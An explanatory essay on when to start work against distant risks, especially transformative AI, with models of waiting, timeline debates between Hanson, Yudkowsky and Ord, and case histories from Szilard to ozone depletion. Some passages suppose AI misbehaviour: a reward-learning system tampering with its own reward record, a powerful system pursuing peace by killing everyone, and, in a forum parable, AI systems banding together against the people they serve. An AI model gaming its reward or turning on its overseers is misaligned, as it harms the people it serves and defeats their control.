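Hanson illustrated this with a technology that is 200 years away on average. If progress is as lumpy as possible, one breakthrough produces the technology, and it is equally likely to come in any year. The chance is then about 0.5% a year, or nearly 10% over the next twenty years, and Hanson agreed that this would be high enough to justify doing something now. If progress comes in many small steps, the lucky and unlucky ones largely cancel out. The technology might then arrive 10% earlier or later than expected, between 180 and 220 years from now. The chance of it arriving in the next twenty years is practically zero.

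He added that people can often tell roughly how far they have come. If researchers are only halfway after seventy years of work, they are unlikely to finish in the next five. He trusted AI researchers with long and varied experience to judge this, because they had seen how many difficulties impressive demonstrations leave out.

Yudkowsky took the opposite view. He described a scenario in which computers improve slowly until a single system suddenly becomes powerful enough to overwhelm everyone else. All useful work on controlling that system would have to be done beforehand, and since nobody could predict the date, people would have to start at once. Hanson agreed that this followed from the scenario, but he thought people greatly overestimated how likely it was.

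He based that on the history of innovation. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly from about 1800, and the largest jumps made up a small part of the total rise. Similarly, the few most cited papers in every academic field receive a relatively small share of all citations. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, was a jump, but thought it no larger than others in the previous seventy years of computing. In 2022, he added that jumps in narrow technologies average out over broad ones such as energy or transport, and that "mental tasks" is a broader category still.

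*Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, a 2019 reply, disputes the evidence from citations. The Poincaré conjecture in mathematics went unproved for about a century until Grigori Perelman announced a proof in 2002. He built on ideas from the 1980s, but nobody knew whether they were on the right track until he succeeded. Citations in mathematics follow the same distribution as in other fields, so that pattern evidently doesn't rule out sudden results.

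This is a fair objection, because citations measure how scientists divide credit, not how suddenly anyone gains a new ability. The locomotive data are better evidence because engineers measured what the machines could do, but they cover only one technology. Hanson wanted better data, and suggested that researchers build many AI systems with different basic designs to measure how much the design matters. If a better design improved performance by 10%, he would keep his view, but if it improved performance a hundredfold, one team could suddenly get far ahead of the others.

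### A simple model of waiting

A small model illustrates how these considerations combine, though it leaves out a great deal. Suppose someone has a fixed amount of effort to spend on preventing a disaster, either now or *t* years from now. Saved effort gains value at a rate *g* per year, because money earns a return and people learn how to use it better. The danger arrives at a constant hazard rate *h*, and effort is useless after it arrives.

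After *t* years, the saved effort is worth *e*<sup>*gt*</sup> times as much, but the chance that the danger hasn't yet come is only *e*<sup>−*ht*</sup>. Waiting therefore multiplies the expected value of the effort by

*e*<sup>*gt*</sup> × *e*<sup>−*ht*</sup> = *e*<sup>(*g* − *h*)*t*</sup>

If *g* is 5% and the hazard rate *h* is 0.5%, waiting 20 years multiplies the value of the effort by about 2.5. If *h* is 10%, waiting multiplies it by only about 0.37. Waiting is better whenever *g* is greater than *h*. A worse disaster may justify far more effort, but it doesn't change when to start, because it raises the value of early and late effort in the same proportion.

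The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave some figures in 2014 that suggest a value for *g*. He thought invested money might earn a few per cent a year after inflation, enough to buy twice as much labour in two or three decades, which is about 3% a year. He also thought that specific research on a risk might be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later. Researchers might pick the wrong risk or the wrong approach, lack tools that someone would later build, or do work that others would have done anyway. If a tenfold gain takes thirty years, it adds nearly 8% a year, which would bring *g* to more than 10%. But the gain from knowledge should shrink as the danger gets closer, because researchers will already know much of what they were waiting to learn.

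Hanson's average of 200 years gives an *h* of at most 0.5%, and he thought the true chance of an early arrival was lower. Ord forecasts a much earlier arrival. In his March 2026 essay for Forethought, *Broad Timelines*, he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. By this he meant AI that is doubling the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours. That chance implies a constant hazard rate of about 4.5%. With *g* at 5%, waiting 20 years would then multiply the value of effort by 1.1. His median date of 2038 implies a rate of about 5.8%, and waiting would multiply the value by 0.86. The model therefore gives almost a tie on Ord's forecasts but clearly favours waiting on Hanson's.

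In this use of the model, *h* is the chance that time to prepare runs out, not the chance of catastrophe. Transformative AI might do no harm, but once it arrived it would be too late to prepare for it.

The model has an absurd consequence if the rates never change. Someone who finds that *g* is greater than *h* should wait twenty years, then another twenty for the same reason, and so would never start.

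### Spreading effort over possible dates

One solution is to drop the assumption that every hour of work is equally useful. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that when people have little idea how hard a problem is, their chance of solving it should rise roughly with the logarithm of total effort. Each doubling of effort then adds the same amount to the chance of success, so going from 10 years of one researcher's work to 20 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

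We can put this rule into the model. Suppose a funder spends a share *x* of its budget now and the rest in 20 years, when each unit will be worth *G* = *e*<sup>*gt*</sup>, or 2.7 units. Let *p* be the chance that the danger comes before then. If it does, only *x* has helped. If it doesn't, the total effort is *x* + *G*(1 − *x*). The funder therefore wants to maximise

*p* ln *x* + (1 − *p*) ln(*x* + *G*(1 − *x*))

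The best share to spend now is *pG*/(*G* − 1), or the whole budget if that comes to more than 1.

| Hazard rate | Chance that the danger comes within 20 years | Value of waiting, if every hour is equally useful | Best share to spend now, with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 2.5 | 15% |
| 2% | 33% | 1.8 | 52% |
| 4.5% | 59% | 1.1 | 94% |
| 10% | 86% | 0.37 | 100% |

If every hour of work is equally useful, the funder should save everything at every hazard rate in the table except 10%. With diminishing returns, it should spend some of the money now even at 0.5%, because otherwise nobody will have done anything if the danger comes early. At 4.5%, the choice is nearly even if every hour is equally useful, but with diminishing returns the case for spending now is strong.

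The logarithm exaggerates this effect because it treats having done no work as infinitely bad. The calculation also assumes that nobody else is working on the problem. If others have already spent heavily on early dangers, a new funder has less reason to spend more on them.

Cotton-Barratt built a model of his own to compare work for a world in which human-level AI comes soon, within 20 years, with work for a world in which it comes 20 to 70 years from now. The value of an extra unit of "soon" work, relative to "later" work, is the product of three ratios:

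- how likely AI is to come soon, compared with later
- how well people can already see what would be useful in each case
- how much work the later problem will receive in total, compared with the soon problem

He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, the early scenario was less than a quarter as likely, but work on it was about three times as valuable, mainly because so few people would have time to do any.

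Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite assumption, that work done today attracts more work later, so that both efforts keep growing until people need the results. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done on each problem. His colleagues' median guess was that the later problem had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, and puts the later problem ahead by about half. He expected the truth to be somewhere between the two results.

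These figures are uncertain. Between five and eight people estimated each ratio, all at an institute that studied existential risk, and their guesses about future work ranged from 1.4 to 30. Multiplying the first model's lowest guesses gives 0.12, and multiplying its highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither kind of work was likely to be hundreds of times better than the other, and that people might be doing too little for the early case. Ord made a similar distinction in August 2026, when he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that work for an early arrival is more concrete and more neglected, but he still wanted a balance of approaches.

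### Slow work and known dates

Some work also has to happen in order. Ord compared it to building a skyscraper, where builders must finish one storey's structure before starting the next. If a solution needs five discoveries, each of which depends on the one before and takes four years, even a huge budget may not produce it in under twenty years.

With a constant hazard rate, how long the work takes makes no difference to the comparison between starting now and waiting. If the work takes *d* years, both an early start and a late one succeed only if the danger doesn't arrive for an extra *d* years, so both are reduced by the same factor, *e*<sup>−*hd*</sup>. The reason to start slow work early is that the money saved by waiting can't buy back the lost time, so the true value of *g* is lower.

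Ord was less sure about this consideration than about any other in his essay. The business examples he knew of needed a head start of a couple of years at most. In the podcast episode *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he gave an example of an idea that took a long time to find. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to scrap bombers in a way that each could verify, and somebody thought of sawing the aircraft in half where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord is probably right that such ideas come only after long thought, but the people who thought of this one were dealing with existing bombers and spy planes, so the example also fits Hanson's view that useful work needs concrete systems.

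If people know roughly when a danger will come, the time needed to prevent it determines how late they can start. Suppose a disaster is due in exactly 30 years and preventing it takes 20. People could let their savings grow for ten years and still finish in time, but if they waited eleven, the work would finish too late to be of any use.

According to the forum post *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, the risk from asteroids is spread roughly evenly over time, while other risks are not, and the causes of a risk can change too. For example, if climate change does enormous damage within a decade, the cause will probably be an unforeseen feedback rather than slow warming from industry.

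The model gives a sensible starting date when the hazard rises over time. Suppose *h* is zero for 20 years and 10% a year after that, with *g* still at 5%. Waiting 20 years multiplies the value of effort by 2.7, but waiting 30 multiplies it by only 1.6. The best time to start is the year *h* overtakes *g*, or earlier if the work is slow. This is close to what Hanson recommended for AI. He thought the hazard was very low in 2019 and would rise gradually and visibly.

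### Will anyone hear an alarm?

Yudkowsky argued that people would get no clear signal to start work. His October 2017 essay *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* discusses experiments in which smoke entered a room where students were working. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. Those in groups responded much less often, because everybody else looked calm and nobody wanted to seem foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but people leave when they hear it because it makes leaving socially safe. Yudkowsky thought that nothing would do the same for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

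He also argued that important inventions often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, sometimes even to the people working on them. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who waits for certainty will act, in words that MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes, when it is "too late to help much, in the best case". (MIRI is the research institute he co-founded.)

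A reader discussing *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) on the website MetaFilter objected that the reverse had happened with AI, since people had been calling it ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. Inventors have sometimes thought success was far off when it was close, and AI researchers have sometimes made the opposite mistake. These mistakes suggest that expert opinion is a poor guide to when a technology will arrive.

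The lack of an alarm isn't enough to justify starting now. People in the year 1000 had no alarm for nuclear weapons, and they were right not to prepare for them. Yudkowsky's argument matters if there is already a fair chance that the danger is near, because it implies that we can't count on finding out in time. Ord likewise writes in his essay for Forethought that uncertainty about transformative AI will probably last until events are under way, when only blunt responses will be possible.

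Hanson could answer that smoke is a poor warning partly because nobody agreed beforehand on how much of it should make people leave. He suggested a system to track which problems AI could and couldn't handle, so that people would know when to begin. This would help people who are afraid of looking foolish, since they could point to a rule. Cotton-Barratt saw that this fear might be strong, because if someone prepares for an event with a 1% chance, the work will look like a waste of twenty years in 99 cases out of 100.

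Even clear warnings may not leave enough time. The 2019 reply to Hanson describes AI systems that improve gradually over a decade or two and cause worse accidents each year. After each accident, people propose ways to prevent the next one, but these fail or make the systems less useful, and researchers keep building more powerful versions. If building dangerous AI takes *N* years and learning to make it safe takes *N* + 5, people will be five years late even if progress is smooth. This answers Hanson's question of why early work would be valuable if AI isn't unusually lumpy, though the reply only offers it as a possibility that safety takes longer.

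A participant in *Linkpost*, a 2022 forum discussion of Hanson's essay, told a story with a similar moral in reply to somebody who doubted that AI systems would band together against the people they were built to serve. European traders reach the imaginary island of Atlantis in 1500. Its laws let the islanders use European technology but forbid them to understand it. The islanders hire European craftsmen and managers, and by 1800 Europeans outnumber them a hundred to one and run almost the whole economy. The participant expected the islanders to lose control long before then, without any sudden jump.

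The story is better evidence that gradual change can be dangerous than that people must prepare for it in advance. The islanders didn't need to foresee anything in 1500, because they could have changed their laws in 1600, when the Europeans were already there.

### Is there anything useful to do early?

In 2015, Scott Alexander reduced the case for early work on AI to five statements:

1. Unless humanity destroys itself first, it will eventually create human-level AI.
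2. AI will then go on to become far more capable than people.
3. Humanity's survival will at some point depend on whether the goals of such AI match its own.
4. Useful research on this problem is possible now.
5. Since it is possible, people should probably start now, because it would be unwise to wait for a clear and present need.

He was more than 95% confident in each of the first three statements and about 50% confident in the last two. His readers mostly agreed with the first three and attacked the rest, which shows that people can accept that a danger is real and still disagree about when to work on it. Someone can even accept the fourth statement and reject the fifth, because research may be possible now but worth two and a half times as much in twenty years.

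His critics asked what would have happened if Alan Turing had tried to prevent computer hacking in 1945. He might have advised people to lock up their punch cards so that German spies couldn't read them. This example makes the same point as Hanson's from the year 1000, but it is harder to dismiss because the gap in time is much shorter.

Alexander replied that nobody was proposing to write the control program for a machine of 2075. He wanted researchers to find problems that affect very broad classes of machine. For example, a system that learns by pursuing a reward may learn to tamper with the reward itself. People with electrodes in certain parts of the brain have pressed the button to stimulate themselves thousands of times an hour. An AI built to cure cancer might change its own record of how much cancer it has cured. Researchers could study that problem in 2015 without knowing what an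 advanced AI would look like, as long as it learned from rewards.

He also answered Hanson's preference for concrete designs by arguing that early systems may be misleading. A weak system with the goal of bringing peace might negotiate, because it has no other means. A far more powerful system with the same goal might calculate that killing everybody is more certain to work. Tests on the weak system would not reveal this. The argument again depends on a kind of lumpiness, though more in behaviour than in ability. If dangerous behaviour appears gradually, tests on weaker systems should catch some of it.

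In the 2022 forum discussion, one participant argued that a two-thirds chance of such a technology within the century would make it "easily the most important thing going on right now". Another pointed out that people also need something to do now that is more useful than investing the money and spending it when concrete problems appear. The timing model supports this second point, because importance alone doesn't determine when to act.

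Ord thought the best way to settle the matter was to separate different kinds of work. In his 2014 essay he compared humanity to someone nearsighted, who can't make out the shape of distant things, and for this reason he would leave most research on specific risks until later. Three kinds of work are better done early:

- choosing a direction, since a wrong course does more harm the longer people follow it
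- improving skills and organisations, since people then have longer to benefit
- attracting people and money, since both can grow

Nearsightedness about future dangers is much less of a problem when building flexible resources. A group that has trained researchers and earned the trust of officials can switch to working on the threat of engineered viruses if AI proves less dangerous than it expected, but a proof about one kind of AI system may be useful for nothing else. Ord guessed that an hour spent early on attracting people to the work could produce a hundred hours of work later.

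He made exceptions for specific research that people may need to do early to find out whether a risk is credible, win the respect of other academics, or sustain a movement that would otherwise have nothing to show. After writing the essay, he added Cotton-Barratt's argument about early arrival, which he thought could have a large effect.

### Is it too early to build a field?

Hanson's critics defend field-building more often than any other kind of early work. Bergal suggested to him that even if AI was far away, people could start a field and gain useful knowledge over time, since some of the problems they studied would probably resemble the later ones. Hanson replied that nobody in the year 1000 should have founded a field of nuclear conflict, because people want a field only just before they use it. He called it "crazy" to build a field now if the danger is ten times further away than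 the time needed to build it.

His rule is reasonable, but applying it requires knowing how long a field takes to build and how long people have before the danger arrives. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years earlier, when Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and not knowing what he was talking about. By 2026 the field had hundreds of members, and governments wanted their advice. This is one success, described by a sympathetic colleague, and fields that failed are harder to notice. But it suggests that building a field takes closer to a decade than a century.

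A simple growth calculation leads to a similar answer. A field that starts with ten people and grows by 20% a year takes about 25 years to reach a thousand, so starting 25 years before the danger makes good sense. Starting 75 years before it could mean paying a thousand people for half a century before anyone needs them. Ord accepted that growth levels off once the most interested people have joined, and he warned that a movement that grows too quickly may change its values or collapse.

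In 2019, Hanson and his critics disagreed by a factor of five or more about how long people have before human-level AI arrives. When Bergal described research on making systems like the existing ones safe, Hanson said he had no objection to it on the assumption that such methods would produce human-level AI within 20 years, but he thought this unlikely. So the dispute about field-building is mostly about dates, and someone who changes their mind about the date should also change their mind about field-building.

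Uncertainty about the date still matters. If the danger is on average 200 years away, as Hanson has it, and a field takes ten years to build, the case for starting now depends on how progress comes. If progress is lumpy, the danger has about a 5% chance of arriving before a field founded today is ready, and each year of delay adds to the risk, but if progress is smooth, the work can wait for well over a century.

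Ord's rule for slow projects is less strict than Hanson's. He reckons a book takes about five years to have any real effect. If there is a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. People often have one option several times better than their next best, so a 20% loss will not usually change what they should do. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should stick with it about half the time.

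### Keeping options open

Waiting has another advantage that the timing model leaves out. In the model, people who wait always do the work eventually, but in reality they may learn that the danger was imaginary and do none. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of being able to decide later, with better information.

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied the idea to the development of wild land, which nobody can fully restore. They showed that if people expect to learn more, a project that can't be undone is worth starting only if its expected benefits exceed its costs by some margin, even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

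Suppose a company could dam a valley that is equally likely to be ordinary or to hold something precious. The dam would earn $10 million if the valley is ordinary and lose $8 million if it holds something precious, so building now is worth $1 million on average. Waiting a year would reveal which kind of valley it is, but would cost $2 million in lost electricity. The company would then build only if the valley is ordinary, and would earn $8 million. Waiting is therefore worth $4 million on average, $3 million more than building now.

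People who fear new technology can argue for delaying releases that can't be undone. Nobody can recall an engineered microbe that has spread, or instructions for making a virus that are already public. If waiting a few years would show whether a release is dangerous, the delay may be worth the lost benefits.

But the same calculation can support Hanson, since spending on preparation can be permanent too. If the dam were instead a factory that could only make vaccines against one kind of engineered virus, and that virus proved impossible, the money would be gone. A government might therefore do better to wait until it knows more. Irreversibility is a reason for caution about any step people can't undo, and often they can undo neither the spending nor the harm. But a government that wastes a budget can usually raise another, while nobody recovers from extinction, so irreversible harm deserves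 more weight than irreversible spending when extinction is at stake.

Option value also depends on learning something in time. If the company could find out what the valley held only by flooding it, it would lose $2 million by waiting a year and learn nothing. Ord expects uncertainty about transformative AI to be of this kind, but Hanson expected people to learn a good deal from systems that fail in small ways first.

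Thinking early sometimes keeps an option open. According to the 2019 reply to Hanson, the AI research people do now affects which kind of AI gets built later, and some kinds may be much harder to make safe. If researchers discover decades ahead that one kind is harder to make safe, the world can choose another fairly easily. Once working code for it is available to everyone, people would have to persuade every government and programmer not to run it.

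Hanson's proposal for a small core of researchers and a system for tracking progress is an inexpensive option of this sort. Its value depends on how fast the core can grow. If a danger required a thousand researchers, a core of a hundred growing at 20% a year would need about thirteen years' notice.

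## What came of early warnings about earlier technologies?

Hanson supported his case for waiting with an imaginary example of people in the year 1000 trying to prepare for nuclear war. Real people have also warned about technologies before any harm occurred, and we can check what came of some of those warnings. Four of the best known concerned nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different organisms), chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and self-replicating nanomachines. They differ in how early the warning came, how much people knew about the technology, and what anyone did about it. It is hardest to establish what would have happened without the warning.

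### Szilard and the atomic bomb

In September 1933, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard was crossing a street in London when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The blog Restricted Data quotes his recollection of imagining an element whose atoms would split when they absorbed a neutron, a particle from the nucleus of another atom, and release two more neutrons. Each of those could split another atom, so the number of atoms splitting would double at every step. After 80 doublings it would reach about 10<sup>24</sup>, the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

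According to AI Impacts, Szilard patented the idea in 1934 and asked the British military to keep it secret, and the military had agreed by 1936. Katja Grace studied Szilard's efforts for MIRI. In her *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein, a historian, says that Szilard never expected the patent to stop the Germans. Szilard wanted British officials to read it and pay for research, but they weren't interested.

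They had good reasons. Nobody had yet seen a reaction of the kind Szilard needed, and physicists only discovered fission, the splitting of uranium, at the end of 1938. His later recollection makes the idea sound closer to fission than it was. In 1934, he thought a neutron might make an atom radioactive, causing it to release another neutron or two, and he wanted to start his search with iridium, 15 places away from uranium in the periodic table. According to an article in Physics Today (1976), Britain's leading physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he was considering. They also suspected him of wanting money and disliked secrecy in science.

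When Szilard heard about fission in early 1939, he realised at once that it might be the reaction he had been looking for. He cabled other physicists to ask them not to publish anything about chain reactions, and set up an experiment that showed that splitting uranium releases neutrons. American, British and Danish scientists agreed to keep quiet, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused. His team published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons for each atom split (the modern figure is about 2.5). According to MIRI's *New report* (2015) on Grace's study of Szilard, the publication of this estimate led several countries to start nuclear weapons programmes.

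Secrecy worked better from 1940, when American physicists began to check papers for sensitive results before journals printed them. Wellerstein considers this Szilard's most important contribution, because checking papers grew into the secrecy system of the wartime bomb project. But in 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He took this as a sign of secret work and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

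The unpublished result most often credited with holding back the German nuclear project was about graphite. A reactor that uses natural uranium needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many of them. Szilard and Enrico Fermi found in 1940 that very pure graphite would work, and Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite and found that it absorbed too many neutrons, so the German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. In the popular story, Fermi's silence kept Germany from building a reactor. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) disputes this. It argues that Fermi and Bothe both used a wrong figure for how carbon scatters neutrons, but that Bothe was right to think German graphite impractical. The Americans could make purer graphite because they had very pure petroleum coke. If so, Fermi's result would have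 helped the Germans less than the story suggests, though it might have prompted them to look for purer material.

Szilard is better known for the letter to President Roosevelt that he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign in August 1939. Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, a popular account of his life, says the letter "eventually led to the creation of the Manhattan Project". Roosevelt first responded by setting up a small committee, which met in October and recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide for measurements, according to Atomic Archive's copy of the official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*.

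Wellerstein thinks the bomb would have come at about the same time without the letter. In 1941, British scientists concluded that the United States could build one, but the chairman of Roosevelt's committee did not pass on their report. A British visitor then convinced Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, and Bush took control of the work. A real bomb-making programme began only in late 1942.

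Szilard's warning came twelve years before the first atomic bombs, but he did nothing effective until the last six of those years. Grace concluded that his efforts probably slowed the German project a little on average, though this may not have mattered, because Germany was far behind for other reasons. His early thinking prepared him to see what fission meant, but Joliot-Curie's team saw it within months without having spent five years on the problem.

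During the war, Szilard, Bush and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr also predicted a nuclear arms race. Bush told President Truman in September 1945 that secrecy would lead to a secret race, and he favoured international control of the bomb. Many people agreed, including some in the military, until relations with the Soviet Union broke down. The three men's forecast was accurate, but it did not prevent the race.

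### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA out of one organism and insert it into another. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to take DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and put it into a kind of bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter that asked researchers everywhere to suspend certain experiments until they could meet to discuss the risks.

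About 150 people met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 and agreed that most research on recombinant DNA could resume with precautions that matched its estimated risk. For the more worrying experiments, laboratories would use sealed cabinets, filtered air and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. The National Institutes of Health, which funds most American medical research, turned these ideas into rules in 1976. It began to relax them within three years, as the experiments caused no illness, and by the early 1980s most of the work needed no special precautions.

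MIRI's *New report* (2015) on Grace's study of Asilomar calls the dangers that prompted the meeting "effectively nonexistent". Experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known that at the time. Grace also found that the dangers the scientists feared were fairly immediate, so Asilomar is an example of prompt caution rather than preparation decades ahead.

The Asilomar meeting seems to have improved general safety in laboratories, and it plausibly helped scientists avoid stricter regulation and keep the public's trust. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier kinds of recombinant DNA research for several months, even though scientists had already drawn up their own rules. Without Asilomar, more governments might have done the same. Whether avoiding that was good depends on whether the research needed outside regulation, a question Grace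 did not try to settle.

Avoiding even a small chance of a cancer epidemic would have justified a few months' delay. The scientists may have done more harm by overlooking other problems. They kept biological weapons off the agenda at Asilomar, although the Soviet Union was then setting up a secret programme that would apply genetic engineering to them. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, by an organiser of a fiftieth-anniversary meeting, says that people came away from the 1975 meeting equating safety with physical containment. Containment is little help with engineered crops, which farmers plant in open fields.

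Scientists have rarely repeated Asilomar. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* defines an "Asilomar" as a case in which researchers call for a halt to their own work until they can meet to discuss it. It counts at least two such cases and several other possible ones.

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, had been in refrigerators since the 1930s and later went into spray cans. Manufacturers liked them because they hardly react with anything. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that this stability made CFCs dangerous. CFCs would drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them up and release chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it to another oxygen atom and can react with more ozone, so one chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Since ozone blocks ultraviolet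 light, its loss would cause more skin cancer and cataracts.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries took similar steps, but the remaining uses kept growing. In May 1985, Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by the end of the century. They later agreed to end production.

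Molina and Rowland were right about the cause, but neither they nor anyone else had predicted the ozone hole. Most calculations gave a loss of a few per cent over many decades. The chemists hadn't known that reactions on the surface of icy clouds over the poles release chlorine in a form that destroys ozone much faster. The preface to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 collection of case histories, mentions ozone holes as an example of the unpleasant surprises that come from ignorance.

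The benefits of acting appear to be very large. Slides from CHE (2013), an American network on health and the environment, cite a United Nations estimate that action on CFCs since 1987 avoids 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. Such figures come from models of what would have happened without that action, because avoided cases can't be counted directly.

They also measure the value of the treaty, not of the 1974 warning. British scientists had been measuring ozone in Antarctica since the 1950s for other reasons, so they would probably have found the hole anyway. But without Molina and Rowland, scientists would have had to work out the cause afterwards. Because of the warning, chemists already had a likely cause when the hole was found, some countries had cut their use of CFCs, and diplomats had signed a general agreement to protect the ozone layer two months before Farman's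 paper appeared. The warning probably saved several years, at a time when CFC production was rising.

### Nanomachines that copy themselves

The American engineer Eric Drexler gave the most speculative of the four warnings. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he described machines about the size of large molecules that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. One that copied itself every 1,000 seconds would multiply to more than 68 billion in ten hours, if materials lasted. Drexler feared that machines tough enough to survive in the wild might consume plants and animals and turn the biosphere to dust, a prospect he called "gray goo".

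Eighteen years later, Drexler largely withdrew his warning about accidents. In a 2004 paper, *Safe exponential manufacturing*, he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing does not require free-roaming replicators. A desktop-sized factory could use tiny tools fixed in place, and it could even make the parts for another factory. These tools could not move about or feed on natural materials. Someone could still build a runaway replicator on purpose, but it would be difficult and have no industrial use. Drexler and Phoenix were more worried about new weapons and an arms race.

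Drexler also said he wished he had never used the phrase "gray goo", because it had made molecular manufacturing famous for a danger he now thought unlikely. Ethicists were already arguing at the time about whether nanotechnology attracted too much speculation. The chemist Richard Smalley doubted that the machines were possible. As of 2026, nobody has built one, so the original warning remains untested.

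The warning about runaway replicators did have one useful result. It led people to recommend never building machines that could survive in the wild, and the Foresight Institute published guidelines to that effect around 2000. The guidelines took almost no resources to produce, but engineers may never need them, or might have reached the same rule as soon as they had something to build.

### Does useful anticipation need a concrete design?

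Hanson claimed that people can't usefully anticipate what will go wrong with a technology until they have a specific design for it. The four cases are a rough test of that claim.

| Technology | Time between warning and harm | Knowledge at the time of the warning | Response | Likely course without the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 12 years | No known reaction that would work | Secret patent, withheld results, letter to Roosevelt | Much the same, with a slightly faster German project |
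| Recombinant DNA | Feared harm never came | A working technique and specific experiments | Moratorium, then containment rules | No epidemic, but perhaps stricter laws |
| CFCs | 11 years until the discovery of the hole | A product in mass use, with well-understood chemistry | Spray-can bans, then a treaty | A slower response and more skin cancer |
| Self-replicating nanomachines | No harm so far | A general idea | Guidelines and safer proposed designs | No visible difference so far |

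Szilard's experience fits Hanson's claim well. For five years, he had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction but didn't know which element could sustain one, and his patent achieved very little. Within weeks of hearing about fission, he knew which experiment to do and which result to keep quiet. Similarly, Drexler lost much of his fear of accidents once he had a more detailed picture of how a molecular factory would work. Biologists could develop weakened bacteria for their experiments only because they knew which species they would use.

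However, having something concrete to study did not guarantee a correct forecast. The scientists at Asilomar had real experiments to study but feared a danger that turned out not to exist. Molina and Rowland did not predict the Antarctic ozone hole, even though they were studying a product that had been on sale for forty years.

People also don't always need as much detail as Hanson's example of a nuclear power plant suggests. Molina and Rowland had one well-understood chemical process and a rough idea of how much CFC was going into the air, and that was enough to justify changing what went into spray cans, even without a detailed model of the polar atmosphere. A better version of Hanson's rule might be that people need to know specifically how something they can already make, or soon could, would do harm.

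The nuclear arms race is a partial exception even to this. Bush and Bohr predicted it from how rival countries behave, and their argument hardly depended on the details of the bomb. But they knew that the United States was building one, and the same forecast would have been of little use in 1925.

Four cases can't establish a rule, and these may be biased in favour of Hanson's. Vague early thinking often helps by preparing someone's mind, which leaves few records. If Szilard had died in 1938 and one of his students had recognised the importance of fission, historians might never have connected the student's insight with Szilard's patent.

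### Fourteen warnings that people ignored

The European Environment Agency's 2001 volume contains 14 case histories of hazards, including asbestos and the collapse of fisheries. Its editors asked every author when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators did about it. Regulators often responded poorly. For example, a British factory inspector described the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last common type until 1999. edie's report on the volume, *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, mentions hundreds of thousands of deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes.

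These histories are good evidence that governments can ignore a sound warning for decades, with terrible results. They are much weaker evidence about whether people can foresee dangers before a technology exists. When the inspector gave her warning, asbestos factories already existed and workers in them were already ill. The agency also admits in its conclusions that nobody could have foreseen the harm in some of the cases.

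The choice of cases is also open to criticism, because the editors started with known disasters and looked back for a warning. In a large enough literature, they were almost certain to find one, since somebody has objected to almost everything. The European Environment Agency acknowledged that most of its authors had taken part in the events they described and had strong views about them. Farman himself wrote the chapter on CFCs. The editors asked authors to judge decisions by what people knew at the time, but that is hard to do once the outcome is known.

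The volume also included no examples of false alarms. The editors looked for precautions that had proved unnecessary, and asked industry to suggest some, but found none they considered good enough. Their candidates for future study included the year 2000 computer problem.

### Were there really only four false alarms?

The agency tried to fill this gap in a second volume in 2013. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for cases in which critics said governments had regulated a harmless activity. They found 88 and concluded that only four were genuine false alarms, meaning that regulators had acted and later scientific evidence gave at least "high confidence", roughly two chances in three, that the suspected risk did not exist. Their cases break down as follows.

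| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Action would have created another risk | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

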